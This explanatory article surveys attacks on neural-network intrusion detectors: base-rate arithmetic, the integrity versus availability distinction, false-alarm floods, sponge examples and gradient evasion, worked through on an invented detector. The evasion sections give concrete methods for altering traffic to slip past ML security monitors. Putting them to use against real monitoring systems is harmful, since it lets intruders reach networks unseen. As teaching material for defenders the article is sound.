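# Integrity attacks on deployed neural networks, with evasion of intrusion detection as the main case

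## How a neural network turns network traffic into an alarm

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is a device or program that monitors traffic at some point in a computer network and raises an alert, or in some installations drops packets, when the traffic looks malicious. Traditional systems compare traffic with signatures, which are fixed patterns. This works well for known attacks but poorly for new ones. For example, a signature that looks for an attachment named "freepics.exe" misses the same malware under the name "freepics2.exe" (Scarfone and Mell, 2007, *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST). Neural networks derive a decision rule from example traffic, so they can catch attacks that have no signature yet. According to Zou, Zhang and colleagues in *Stealthy Network Attacks that can Evade Neural Network Based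 Detectors*, security companies including Splunk, FireEye and Fortinet have been adding neural networks to their products.

A rule learned from examples has its own weakness, because an attacker can shape malicious traffic so that the network scores it as normal. The detector keeps running but gives the answer the attacker wants. This is an integrity attack, whereas an availability attack keeps users from getting timely, usable outputs. How an attacker could change the detector's answer depends on the steps that produce it.

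### From packets to features

Data crosses a network in packets. Each packet has a header, which holds addresses and other delivery information, and usually a payload, which holds the content. A detector first captures packets and parses them, which means reading the raw bytes and picking out facts such as arrival time, size, sender and receiver.

A single packet reveals little. A request to open a connection can look the same whether it comes from an ordinary visitor to a website or is one of millions sent to overwhelm the server. Many detectors therefore group packets into flows, each made up of all the packets of one connection, and compute numbers for each flow, such as packets per second, average packet size, and the amount of data sent in each direction. These numbers, called features, are the neural network's only input.

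Detectors vary widely in the features they use. In *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) study detectors that use statistical patterns such as packet sizes and delays and ignore the payload. Such detectors have become popular partly because they still work when the payload is encrypted. Zou and colleagues study small neural networks that take selected packet bytes as input.

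Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018) designed Kitsune, a detector that researchers often use as a test case, to run on cheap hardware such as a home router. Kitsune computes features each time a packet arrives, without waiting for the flow to finish. It calculates 23 statistics about the recent traffic from the packet's sender and between the sender and the receiver, covering packet sizes, packet counts, the delays between packets and the relation between outgoing and incoming data. It calculates each statistic over five time windows, from 100 milliseconds to one minute, which makes 115 features.

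Storing every recent packet would take too much memory, so Kitsune keeps running totals in which older packets count for less. For packet size, it holds a weight w (in effect a count of packets), the sum of the sizes and the sum of their squares. When a new packet arrives t seconds after the last one, Kitsune multiplies all three totals by 2^(−λt) and then adds the new packet. The mean size is the sum divided by w, and the standard deviation is calculated from all three totals. With λ = 1, a packet counts half as much after one second and a quarter as much after two. Because the same packet size enters totals for the sender, the channel and the connection in all five windows, changing one packet changes dozens of features at once.

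### A score and a threshold

The model turns the features into a score, and the detector compares the score with a threshold. As an invented example, a small detector uses three features of a flow: its packet rate, its mean packet size, and the share of its bytes that the server sends. All three are standardised, so a packet rate of 1.5 is 1.5 standard deviations above the average in the training traffic.

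The detector multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and adds a constant, the bias. Suppose a malicious flow sends small packets quickly and gets little back from the server:

| Feature | Value for this flow | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet rate | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Mean packet size | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Server's share of bytes | −0.6 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bias | | | −0.5 |
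| Weighted sum | | | 2.3 |

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts the weighted sum z into a score between 0 and 1. For z = 2.3 the score is about 0.91. The detector flags the flow because this score is above the threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to a weighted sum of zero. An average flow, with all three features at zero, has a weighted sum of −0.5 and a score of about 0.38, so the detector lets it pass.

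This detector is a single artificial neuron. A full network has layers of neurons, with each layer taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, and its decision boundary can bend, unlike that of a weighted sum of three features. Like the single neuron, the

full network makes its decision by comparing a final number with a cut-off.

The weights come from training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, distinguishes the training stage, in which an algorithm fits the model to data, from the deployment stage, in which the finished model makes predictions on new data. In a typical deployed detector the weights no longer change, but some systems keep learning from live traffic. Scarfone and Mell warn that an attacker who increases malicious activity gradually enough may get a continually updated detector to treat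 it as normal.

### Learning from attacks or from normal traffic

The most common neural detector is a classifier. An expert collects traffic, labels each example as normal or as an attack, and trains the network to reproduce the labels. One detector in Zou and colleagues' experiments detects ARP poisoning, in which an attacker sends false answers about which machine on a local network holds which address. The network takes 42 bytes from each packet, passes them through one hidden layer of 35 neurons, and classifies the packet as benign or malicious. Its training set contained 9,584 packets, about half of them malicious. On separate test packets, it detected 99.59% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 0.08% of the normal packets.

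Those figures are excellent, but they are for an attack that was in the training data. Mirsky and colleagues object that a classifier can identify only the classes in its training set, and that nobody can collect every kind of malicious traffic in advance. Labelling also takes experts' time, and normal traffic differs from one network to the next.

Their alternative is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to output a copy of its own input. The designer makes the middle layer narrower than the input so that the network can't simply pass every number straight through. The network then has to compress the input, and it can do that well only by exploiting regularities in the training data, such as the fact that packet rate and bandwidth usually rise together. If the training data contain only normal traffic, the network reconstructs normal traffic accurately and other traffic badly. The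 detector measures the reconstruction error as the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between the input values and their reconstructions.

Suppose an autoencoder with three inputs receives (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) from a normal packet and returns (0.2, 0.5, 0.6). The error is about 0.06. From an attack packet it receives (0.9, 0.1, 0.6), a combination absent from the training data, and returns (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). The error is about 0.34, so a threshold of 0.1 would separate the two packets.

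Kitsune uses a collection of small autoencoders instead of one large one. During training it groups the 115 features by how closely they vary together, with at most ten features per group in one of the two settings that Mirsky and colleagues tested. Each group gets its own autoencoder. A final autoencoder takes the errors of all the others as input and learns which patterns of error are normal on that network, so an unusual combination of small errors can score higher than their sum would suggest. The final autoencoder's reconstruction error is the anomaly score. The simplest alarm threshold is the highest score seen during training, which the operator can multiply by a factor greater than one to make the system less sensitive. Mirsky and colleagues trained Kitsune on the first million packets of each recording, using each packet once, and then ran it on the rest with its weights fixed.

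This scheme needs no labeled attacks, but the training traffic has to be clean. Mirsky and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder who is already active when Kitsune starts learning may escape detection. The detector can also flag harmless traffic because it is unusual. For example, it is likely to flag a monthly backup of large files if no backup ran during training. To evade a classifier, an attacker has to alter traffic so that it falls on the benign side of the boundary the classifier learned between normal examples and known attacks. An autoencoder instead passes traffic that it can reconstruct well, which usually means traffic with the same internal regularities as the normal traffic of the monitored network.

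### Why false alarms constrain the threshold

Either design makes two kinds of error. A false negative is malicious traffic that the detector passes as normal, and a false positive is normal traffic that it flags as malicious. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) points out that a detector that flags everything catches every intrusion but is useless.

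What makes the trade so awkward is that attacks are rare. In a later version of the argument, Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagines a small site that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. The share of alarms that are real follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(intrusion | alarm) = P(I) · P(A | I) / [P(I) · P(A | I) + P(not I) · P(A | not I)]

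Here P(I) is the share of events that are intrusions, 2 in 100,000. P(A | I) is the detection rate and P(A | not I) the false positive rate. If the detector catches every intrusion and raises one false alarm per 100,000 normal events, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises one false alarm per 1,000 normal events, there are about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones, so about 2% are real. The detection rate matters much less. Lowering it from 100% to 70% in the first case reduces the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson expected that the person on duty would soon learn to ignore a system whose alarms were mostly false.

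The ARP detector's 0.08% false positive rate comes from a test set that was about half attacks. At Axelsson's base rate, the same calculation gives only about one real alarm in forty. Mirsky and colleagues report how many malicious packets Kitsune catches with the threshold set to allow a false positive rate of 0.001. They chose this rate, which they call very low, because analysts' time is expensive. One of the cameras in their test network sent about 195 packets a second, which is nearly 17 million a day. If every flagged packet raised its own alert, that camera alone would produce about 17,000 false alerts a day. An operator would group alerts or raise the threshold. Mirsky and colleagues also measured detection with the threshold high enough to give no false positives.

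Organisations differ in how they balance false positives against missed attacks. Scarfone and Mell wrote in 2007 that many accept extra false positives to miss fewer attacks, and pay for the analysts to sort them out. That is more practical when a false positive takes a few minutes of someone's time than when it cuts off a customer. In either case the threshold can only go so low, and an attacker can evade detection by keeping a flow's score below it. If the operator of the invented detector raised its threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 to reduce the number of alarms, the malicious flow with a score of 0.91 would get through unaltered.

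### Watching a copy or standing in the way

A passive monitor receives a copy of the traffic, either from a switch port that mirrors the switch's traffic or from a tap on the cable. Zou and colleagues describe this as the usual arrangement for neural detectors, with existing equipment capturing the packets and sending them to a central machine, perhaps in a cloud, that runs the model. A passive monitor can alert people to an attack but generally cannot reliably stop it, because the original packets have already gone on to their destination.

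Traffic has to pass through an in-line detector. Liu and colleagues set out to evade in-line detectors that forward benign traffic and drop or slow malicious traffic. These detectors act on individual packets rather than whole source addresses, because one address may belong to a gateway that serves many legitimate users. A false negative lets an attack reach a machine that the detector could have protected.

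An in-line detector also lets an outsider infer its verdicts. If a machine behind the detector replies, the traffic got through, and if no reply comes, the detector probably dropped it. Liu and colleagues build their attack on this one bit of feedback. A passive monitor doesn't provide this feedback, so an outsider would have to guess its verdict from what the defenders do next.

### Where an attacker can intervene

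*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) treats the whole path from data collection to final action as open to attack, and uses intrusion detection as one example. The most accessible point is the traffic, because anyone who can send packets can change their timing, size or number, which changes the features.

An attacker can interfere with feature extraction by editing captured packets or computed features before they reach the model. Several academic attacks on neural detectors assume the attacker can do this, an assumption Zou and colleagues consider unrealistic. An intruder who has taken over an ordinary user account can send packets from that machine but has no permission to alter stored captures, which defenders usually guard closely. A subtler method needs only traffic. Scarfone and Mell describe attackers who encode text in a form that the target machine can interpret, hoping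 that the monitor cannot.

Further along the path, an attacker with access to the device could alter the stored model, for instance by changing its weights, so that it scores unaltered malicious traffic as normal. The attacker could instead tamper with the model's output, suppressing the alert or the instruction to drop the traffic. Both attacks require access to the defender's own systems, which someone sending packets from outside does not have.

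The attacker's knowledge matters as much as their position. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Few real intruders know this much, but the assumption is useful for testing a detector against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as which features the detector uses but not its weights.

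Some black-box systems return a score with every answer. Others return only the final decision, which is called hard-label access. An in-line detector gives this kind of access when it passes or drops a flow. With white-box access to the invented detector, an attacker can read the three weights and calculate how far each feature has to move. An attacker who sees scores can try a slower packet rate, see the score fall from 0.91 to 0.85 and know that the change helped. With hard-label access, the attacker sees the flow dropped both times and can't tell whether a change helped until the score falls below 0.5.

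## How an integrity attack differs from denial of service

An intruder can get past a detector by lowering the score of the malicious flow, which is an integrity attack, or by crashing the detector or giving it so much work that it falls behind, which is an availability attack (also known as denial of service). Either attack can deliver the same malicious flow to the same machine, so the result alone isn't enough to distinguish them, and researchers have defined the distinction in different ways.

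### How researchers have drawn the line

The distinction is older than neural detectors. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, separated attacks on a detector's accuracy, which make it report an intrusion that didn't happen or miss one that did, from attacks on its availability, which stop it from working. Their attacks on accuracy relied on the fact that a detector and the machine it protects may treat the same packet differently. If the detector accepts a packet that the machine discards, an attacker can insert extra characters into the detector's copy of a message so that it no longer matches the signature. Ptacek and Newsham tried this and related tricks on four of the most popular commercial products, and each kind of attack worked on all four.

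In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) applied the distinction to detectors that learn, but drew it differently. They defined an integrity attack as one that produces false negatives, and an availability attack as one that produces so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes effectively unusable. They had in mind an administrator who has to switch the detector off.

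By 2010 the emphasis had shifted to false positives. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives a classifier an integrity goal, keeping attackers away from the system's assets, and an availability goal, keeping them from interfering with normal operation. False negatives defeat the integrity goal by letting hostile traffic in, while false positives tend to defeat the availability goal because the classifier itself turns legitimate traffic away. One of the paper's examples is an unscrupulous merchant who wants a detector to block a competitor's customers as intruders. A few wrongly blocked connections count as an availability attack under the 2010 definition, but under the 2006 definition they count only if they make the system unusable for somebody. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in a paper also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, give both versions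 on the same page.

Papernot and colleagues define an integrity attack as one in which the attacker induces outputs of their own choosing, whichever direction the errors go. One of their examples is causing false positives in a face recognition system, which the 2010 scheme would probably put under availability. Another is pushing a model's confidence below the level at which an intrusion detector raises an alarm, as the attacker of the invented detector does by bringing a score of 0.91 under 0.5. They treat availability as access to meaningful outputs and call it "ill defined" for a model in isolation. A file of weights can contain a bad decision rule, but it can't be late or unreachable until someone runs it as part of a system.

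In the NIST catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues, an integrity violation forces the system to produce predictions that align with the adversary's objective, while an availability breakdown disrupts other people's "timely and reliable access" to the system's services. The catalogue places energy-latency attacks, which slow a model down or increase its power use, under availability. Some techniques can serve either kind of attack. The catalogue lists training-data poisoning under both headings because an attacker can use it to get one chosen network flow through or to ruin the model for everybody.

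Much of the disagreement arises because the papers consider different effects of an attack. Barreno and colleagues consider what happens to the network behind the detector, Papernot and colleagues consider the model's output, and Vassilev and colleagues consider the service that users receive. All three classify an attack as an integrity attack when a malicious flow passes as normal, but they disagree about how to classify attacks that cause false positives.

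In *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019), the example of an integrity violation is malware that crafts packets to fool a neural intrusion detector. The example of denial of service is an attacker who prevents smart cameras from classifying recordings properly, so that no alarm goes off. If the cameras keep running and return the wrong label, this is the same kind of attack as the one on the detector, and the survey puts it in a different category.

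### Ten thousand flows

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 flows in a day, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 95 of them and raises 50 false alarms. One attacker alters traffic so that 40 of the 95 flows pass as normal. On another day, a different attacker leaves the malicious flows alone and gets the detector to flag 3,000 normal flows, perhaps by corrupting its training data.

| | Ordinary day | 40 flows hidden | 3,000 false alarms |
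|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious flows caught | 95 | 55 | 95 |
| Malicious flows missed | 5 | 45 | 5 |
| False alarms | 50 | 50 | 3,000 |
| All alarms | 145 | 105 | 3,095 |
| Detection rate | 95% | 55% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 0.5% | 30.3% |
| Share of alarms that are real | 65.5% | 52.4% | 3.1% |
| Accuracy | 99.45% | 99.05% | 69.95% |

Accuracy, the share of all flows that the detector classifies correctly, barely falls when an attacker hides malicious flows, because 99% of the traffic is normal and the detector classifies that traffic as before. Hiding all 100 malicious flows would lower accuracy only to 98.5%. A detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 99%.

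The detection rate shows the damage clearly, but an operator can't calculate it for live traffic because nobody knows which flows are malicious. The operator sees 105 alarms instead of the usual 145, which could just mean a quiet day. If the operator investigates the alarms, a somewhat smaller share than usual turns out to be real, but that is also easy to attribute to chance.

Running the detector on recorded attacks wouldn't help much either. Barreno and colleagues suggested this check in their 2006 paper to detect tampering with training, but an evasion attack doesn't change the model. The detector would still catch about 95% of the recorded attacks, because the recordings don't contain the attacker's alterations.

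The attacker behind the 3,000 false alarms has a different goal and is much easier to notice. The number of alarms rises more than twentyfold, and the people on duty know within minutes that something is wrong, though they may not know what. If the detector is in-line and drops what it flags, it blocks almost a third of normal flows, so customers notice too. The problem is visible in both accuracy and the false positive rate. The detection rate, where the hidden flows showed up, stays at 95%.

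The attacks also differ in how long their effects last. An evasion attack doesn't change the detector, which scores the next unaltered malicious flow as usual. But the same alteration will probably keep working until somebody changes the model, and an intruder who got in may stay in. A flood of traffic generally stops doing harm soon after the attacker stops sending it, apart from the backlog. Corrupted training data is an exception, since its effects last until the operator retrains the model. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, therefore treat persistence as a separate property, which depends on how the attacker delivers the attack rather than on whether it targets integrity or availability.

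Barreno and colleagues observed in 2010 that users who notice a classifier failing may lose confidence in it and abandon it, and that the risks can be even greater if they don't notice the failure.

### When false alarms hide a real one

An intruder can use the flood of false alarms, which looks like denial of service, for the same purpose as an altered flow. If one analyst works an eight-hour shift and takes two minutes to check an alarm, the 145 alarms on the ordinary day take just under five hours, while the 3,095 alarms in the flood would take 103 hours. The analyst can check 240 of those in one shift. If they come up in random order, the analyst sees about seven of the 95 malicious flows that the detector caught. The attacker who altered 40 flows still left 55 real alarms, and the analyst could check every alarm that day within the shift.

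An attacker doesn't need access to the training data to cause this. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) warned that attackers can generate decoy false positives at will in Snort, a widely used signature-based detector. Snort's signatures are public, so anyone can work out what triggers them. To flood a neural classifier with false alarms, an attacker would need harmless traffic that scores above the threshold. An autoencoder may be easier to trigger, because it flags any traffic it reconstructs badly, and traffic can be unusual in many ways.

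*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports an experiment on how false alarms affect the people who read them. Participants judged whether simulated alarms were true or false. For one group 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other 86%. The median participant in the 86% group took 40% longer and had 47% lower precision, the share of alarms accepted as real that were real. The groups did not differ significantly in sensitivity, the share of real alarms that participants recognised.

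The higher share of false alarms could by itself explain most of the drop in precision. An analyst who recognises 80% of real alarms and wrongly accepts 20% of false ones has a precision of 80% when half of the alarms are false, but 39% when 86% are false, with no change in judgement. That fall of about half is close to what the experiment found, and it follows from the same arithmetic as Axelsson's base-rate argument. The slowdown is better evidence that false alarms wear people down. The unchanged sensitivity suggests that participants could still recognise a real alarm when they got to it. In the example above, most of the harm comes from the real alarms that the analyst never reaches.

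Operators can try to limit the flood of alerts before it reaches anyone. In *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Tedesco and Aickelin combine a token bucket, which caps the rate of alerts while allowing short bursts, with an algorithm that correlates incoming alerts. They aim to make floods require too many resources to mount, but don't expect to stop them completely.

Other responses help the attacker. An operator might switch the detector off, or raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, which lets more malicious flows through without the attacker having to alter them. Huang and colleagues describe a similar outcome for SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from the mail it receives. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words, the filter learns to associate those words with spam, and it starts to block legitimate mail. A user who keeps losing real messages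 is likely to disable the filter and then see the spammer's advertisements, so the false positives lead to a false negative.

### Inputs that exhaust time or energy

A classical flood overwhelms a system with a large volume of traffic. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) showed that a single input of ordinary size can make a neural network do far more computation than usual. They called such inputs sponge examples because they soak up energy, and believed theirs was the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning part of a system.

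The attack exploits the gap between the average and worst-case computation that inputs require. A language model splits text into pieces called tokens, and common words need few of them. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", a 16-letter word that becomes four tokens, or seven with one typing error. A string of the same length with a slash after every letter becomes 16. The model has to process every token, and a translation model also produces its output one token at a time, so longer representations mean more passes through the network. The attack can also exploit hardware that skips multiplications by zero, because an input that leaves fewer zeros inside the network makes the hardware do more of them.

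Sponge examples often increased the time and energy that language models used by a factor of 30. In a test on Microsoft's online translator, a 50-character input raised the response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. The effect on image models was weaker.

This is an availability attack even when every answer is right. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), which extends the idea to networks whose neurons communicate in spikes, describes sponge examples as inputs that maximise energy use without changing the predicted class. As Gu and colleagues point out, a monitor that tracks only accuracy may therefore miss the attack, and limits on the number or size of requests may not stop it, since one well-formed request is enough to cause harm. A pure latency attack would leave every row in the table of 10,000 flows the same as on the ordinary day, so an operator would have to measure response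 times to detect it.

Slowing a model down doesn't always make the system fail. Gu and colleagues stress that the outcome depends on how much slack the system has, whether delays accumulate, and how it handles late answers. Suppose an in-line detector needs 2 milliseconds per flow and a new flow arrives every 4 milliseconds, so it is idle half the time. An attacker then sends flows that take 30 times as long, or 60 milliseconds each. An occasional slow flow causes a short queue that soon clears. But if more than about one flow in 29 is slow, the average processing time exceeds 4 milliseconds and the backlog grows for as long as the attack lasts.

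An attacker probably could not do this to the neural network in an intrusion detector. Isakov and colleagues argue that a feedforward network, in which data passes once from input to output, has a fixed running time, so an attacker cannot slow it down. They may overstate this slightly, because hardware that skips zeros makes the running time depend on the input. Still, the small ARP detector in Zou and colleagues' experiments does the same calculations whatever the packet contains, so an attacker would gain little by choosing the packet's bytes.

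The stages before the model are easier to exhaust. A monitor has to follow the traffic of every machine on the network, while each machine handles only its own. Ptacek and Newsham list processor time, memory, disk space and network capacity as resources an attacker can use up. A monitor has to store the pieces of a fragmented packet until the rest arrive, and many systems of the time searched the whole list of stored pieces whenever a new one came in, so the search slowed as the list grew. A neural detector that computes features for each flow similarly has to keep records for every open flow.

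Some attacks damage both speed and correctness. Gu and colleagues describe one called Groundswell, which fills an image with phantom objects so that an object detector must sort through thousands of extra candidates. In its most aggressive setting, the time per image rises from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, past the 30-millisecond limit its designers adopted for automated driving, and the detector finds only 18% of the objects it found before. A gentler setting preserves 64% of them but takes 24 milliseconds, within the limit. In these tests, the detector exceeded the limit only when it also lost most of the objects. Gu and colleagues also report an independent evaluation of four related attacks, none of which carried over to other versions or sizes of the target model.

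### A model reduced to random answers

An attacker might damage a model so badly, for instance by flipping bits in its stored weights, that its answers are no better than coin tosses. Of the 10,000 flows, such a detector would flag about 50 malicious ones and 4,950 normal ones, and its accuracy would be 50%. Only 1% of its 5,000 alarms would be real, the same as the share of malicious flows in the traffic, so an alarm would not help the operator tell whether a flow is malicious.

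Under Barreno and colleagues' 2006 definition, this is an availability attack, because errors of both kinds have made the system unusable. Papernot and colleagues would probably agree, since they say availability attacks aim to make a model inconsistent or unreliable. Shumailov and colleagues are more hesitant. They allow that poisoning which reduces accuracy "may be seen in some contexts as reducing availability", but they group run-time bit errors that degrade a model with attacks on confidentiality or integrity.

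Making a detector answer at random can be called an integrity attack because the answers arrive on time but are wrong. However, the attacker doesn't choose those answers. If an intrusion takes ten flows, the chance that the random detector flags none of them is about 1 in 1,000. The intruder therefore benefits only in the same way as an attacker who floods the system with alarms, because nobody can pick out the real ones.

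A model damaged so that it labels every flow "normal" is just as useless to the operator, but the intruder knows in advance that all ten flows will pass. Its metrics also look far better, with 99% accuracy and no false alarms, although an operator used to 145 alarms a day should find the silence suspicious. This is an integrity attack under all the definitions. The two models differ in whether the attacker can count on a particular output.

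### Stopping a monitor that fails open

A protective device that fails closed blocks all traffic when it stops working, so the network is unreachable but protected. If the device fails open, traffic continues without protection. Ptacek and Newsham say that good firewalls fail closed. A passive monitor can't fail closed, because the traffic doesn't pass through it.

Crashing a firewall that fails closed also cuts the intruder off. Ptacek and Newsham therefore describe a basic goal of attackers as making the detector fail without losing access to the machines behind it. Crashing a passive monitor achieves this. If the monitor in the example were down all day, all 100 malicious flows would arrive without raising an alarm, whereas altering the traffic got only 45 past it unnoticed.

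After an evasion attack, the log contains a score for every flow, but some of the scores are wrong. A denial-of-service attack that crashes the monitor leaves a gap in the log. An operator who checks that the monitor is still producing output will find the gap quickly, and may be able to examine the missed traffic later if another device stored it. The same check does not detect an evasion attack, because the monitor still scores every flow.

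When an in-line detector takes too long to score a flow, the operator's fallback policy determines whether it forwards or blocks that flow. An operator who needs to avoid outages may have it forward any flow it hasn't scored within, for example, 50 milliseconds. An attacker who slows the detector enough can then get malicious flows through without changing any scores. Blocking unscored flows keeps the intruder out, but the same slowdown then cuts off customers. This is why Gu and colleagues include the fallback policy among the factors that determine the effect of a delay.

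An integrity attack can also cause a denial of service. Some detectors respond to an alarm by blocking the address that the traffic seems to come from, which senders can forge in many kinds of traffic. Ptacek and Newsham warn that an attacker can send what looks like an attack from the address of, for example, the network's DNS servers, which translate names into numerical addresses. The detector then blocks those servers, and much of the network stops working for its own users. The detector is running normally throughout, but its output is wrong in a way the attacker chose.

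### Asking which asset is harmed

Both of these cases are easier to classify once it is clear which system is under discussion. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues reserved the word "attack" for attacks on the learning system and used "intrusion" for attacks on the computers it protects. An attack on the detector can be classified by whether it harms the decision or people's access to it, regardless of what then happens to the network. If the detector returns a decision that the attacker wanted and could count on, the attack is on integrity. If users can't get a decision in time, or can't use the ones they get, the attack is on availability.

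| Case | What the attacker harms at the detector | Effect on the network behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered flow passes as normal | The decision (integrity) | An intruder gets in |
| Forged traffic makes the detector block a legitimate address | The decision (integrity) | Users lose a service |
| Flood of false alarms | Access to usable decisions (availability) | Real intrusions may go unread |
| Input that takes too long to score | Access to a timely decision (availability) | Exposure or an outage, depending on the fallback |
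| Model reduced to random answers | Access to usable decisions (availability) | Some intrusions pass, by luck |
| Crash of a passive monitor | Access to any decision (availability) | Intruders go unobserved |

The merchant's attack, which gets a detector to block a competitor's customers, belongs in the same category as the forged traffic. It harms both the detector's integrity and the availability of the competitor's shop. Barreno and colleagues called this an availability attack in 2010 because they were looking at the traffic that the classifier turns away. Their description is compatible with Papernot and colleagues' definition, which is based on the output the attacker chooses.

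The test is hardest to apply to the flood of false alarms. Each decoy alarm is an output that the attacker wanted, so the alarms viewed one at a time would look like thousands of small integrity violations. It makes more sense to classify the attack by what the operator loses. The attacker has no use for any particular decoy, and the flood works only because staff can't find the 95 correct decisions among the rest. Papernot and colleagues similarly assign behaviour that prevents access to meaningful outputs to availability, even though the attacker induces that behaviour too.

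The type of attack also affects which defenses could stop it. Spare capacity, limits on the work done for each flow and an alert when the monitor goes silent all help keep the detector available. They don't help when the detector is running normally but misses a malicious flow because it gives the flow a score of 0.4. To prevent that, the defender has to make the score harder to change, and how to do so depends on how an attacker finds modifications that change it.

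## Finding an input change that flips the decision

An attacker who wants a malicious flow to pass has to find a change to its features that brings the score below the threshold. Researchers treat this as an optimisation problem in which the goal is to find a small change that flips the decision. According to the NIST catalogue, attacks of this kind on linear spam filters date back to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently extended them to neural networks by following the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the output changes with each input.

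### What the attacker minimises

The decision itself is a poor guide for the search, because most small changes to a flow leave it as it was. The attacker needs a quantity that falls gradually as the flow gets closer to passing. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven candidates. The most effective one uses the scores that the network computes for each class before it turns them into probabilities:

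f(x′) = (highest Z_i(x′) among classes i other than t) − Z_t(x′)

Here x′ is the altered input, t is the class the attacker wants, and Z_i is the score of class i. For an intrusion detector, t is "normal", so f is the highest attack score minus the normal score. The attack succeeds once f is zero or less. Suppose a detector gives a flow scores of 3.2 for port scanning, 1.8 for denial of service and 1.0 for normal traffic. Then f is 2.2. Cutting the scanning score to 1.5 would not be enough, because denial of service would then have the highest score and f would still be 0.8. The invented detector has a single output, so f is its weighted sum, 2.3.

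Carlini and Wagner minimise the size of the change plus c times f. They count f as zero once it goes negative, so once the attack succeeds, the search only makes the change smaller. If c is too small, the search finds a tiny change that fails, and if c is too large, it finds a change that succeeds but is bigger than necessary. On images of handwritten digits, the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1 and always worked with c above 1, so they search for the smallest c that succeeds.

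The answer also depends on how the attacker measures size. The three usual measures are the number of features changed (L0), the straight-line distance (L2) and the largest change to any one feature (L∞). For the malicious flow in the invented example, each gives a different cheapest way to bring the weighted sum to zero:

| Measure kept small | Packet rate | Mean packet size | Server's share of bytes |
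|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | −1.92 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 | −0.90 | +0.60 | +0.75 |
| L∞ | −0.77 | +0.77 | +0.77 |

In image research the change has to be small so that people don't notice it. Clements, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*, point out that this reason doesn't apply to network traffic, because nobody reads it bit by bit. They prefer to measure the change by L0, the number of features altered, because an attacker would rather alter few features than many. Attackers also have reason to keep changes small because a heavily altered flow may no longer do what they sent it to do.

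An autoencoder has no class scores, so the attacker lowers the reconstruction error instead. In the earlier example, the autoencoder turned the attack packet (0.9, 0.1, 0.6) into (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), an error of 0.34 against a threshold of 0.1. Moving the input 80% of the way towards its reconstruction, to (0.5, 0.34, 0.6), would cut the error to 0.07 if the reconstruction stayed the same. But the reconstruction changes with the input, and the gradient of the error accounts for both changes. In Kitsune, this gradient runs back through the final autoencoder and the small ones that feed it.

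### Following the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method. It takes one step in which every feature moves by the same amount e, up or down according to the sign of its gradient:

x′ = x − e · sign(gradient of f at x)

For a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights. The invented detector's weights are 1.2, −0.8 and −1.0, so the attacker lowers the packet rate by e and raises the other two features by e. The weighted sum falls by (1.2 + 0.8 + 1.0)e, or 3.0e. Since it starts at 2.3, an e of about 0.77 is enough. With e = 0.8, the features go from (1.5, −0.5, −0.6) to (0.7, 0.3, 0.2), the weighted sum becomes −0.1 and the score drops from 0.91 to about 0.475, below the threshold of 0.5. No other change within the same limit lowers the sum further, which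 is why Goodfellow and colleagues call the method exact for this type of model. The calculation assumes that the attacker can set each feature independently, which real traffic rarely allows.

A shift of 0.8 standard deviations in every feature is a large change. A much smaller shift is enough to flip a model with many inputs, because the small contributions add up. If a model has n features, its weights have an average size of m, and every feature moves by e in the direction that helps the attacker, the sum changes by e · m · n. If the invented detector had 115 features, as many as Kitsune has, and its weights still averaged 1.0 in size and the flow still scored 2.3, an e of 0.02 would be enough. This exaggerates the effect somewhat, since models with more features tend to have smaller weights. If the weights shrank with the square root of the number of features, e would have to be about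 0.12, which is still less than a sixth of the original 0.77.

Random changes don't add up like this. If each of the 115 features moved by 0.02 in a random direction, most of the contributions would cancel, and the sum would typically shift by about 0.2 either way. Goodfellow and colleagues give this as the reason training a model on noisy inputs does little to protect it. A detector can therefore cope well with ordinary network jitter and still be easy to evade with a coordinated change of the same size.

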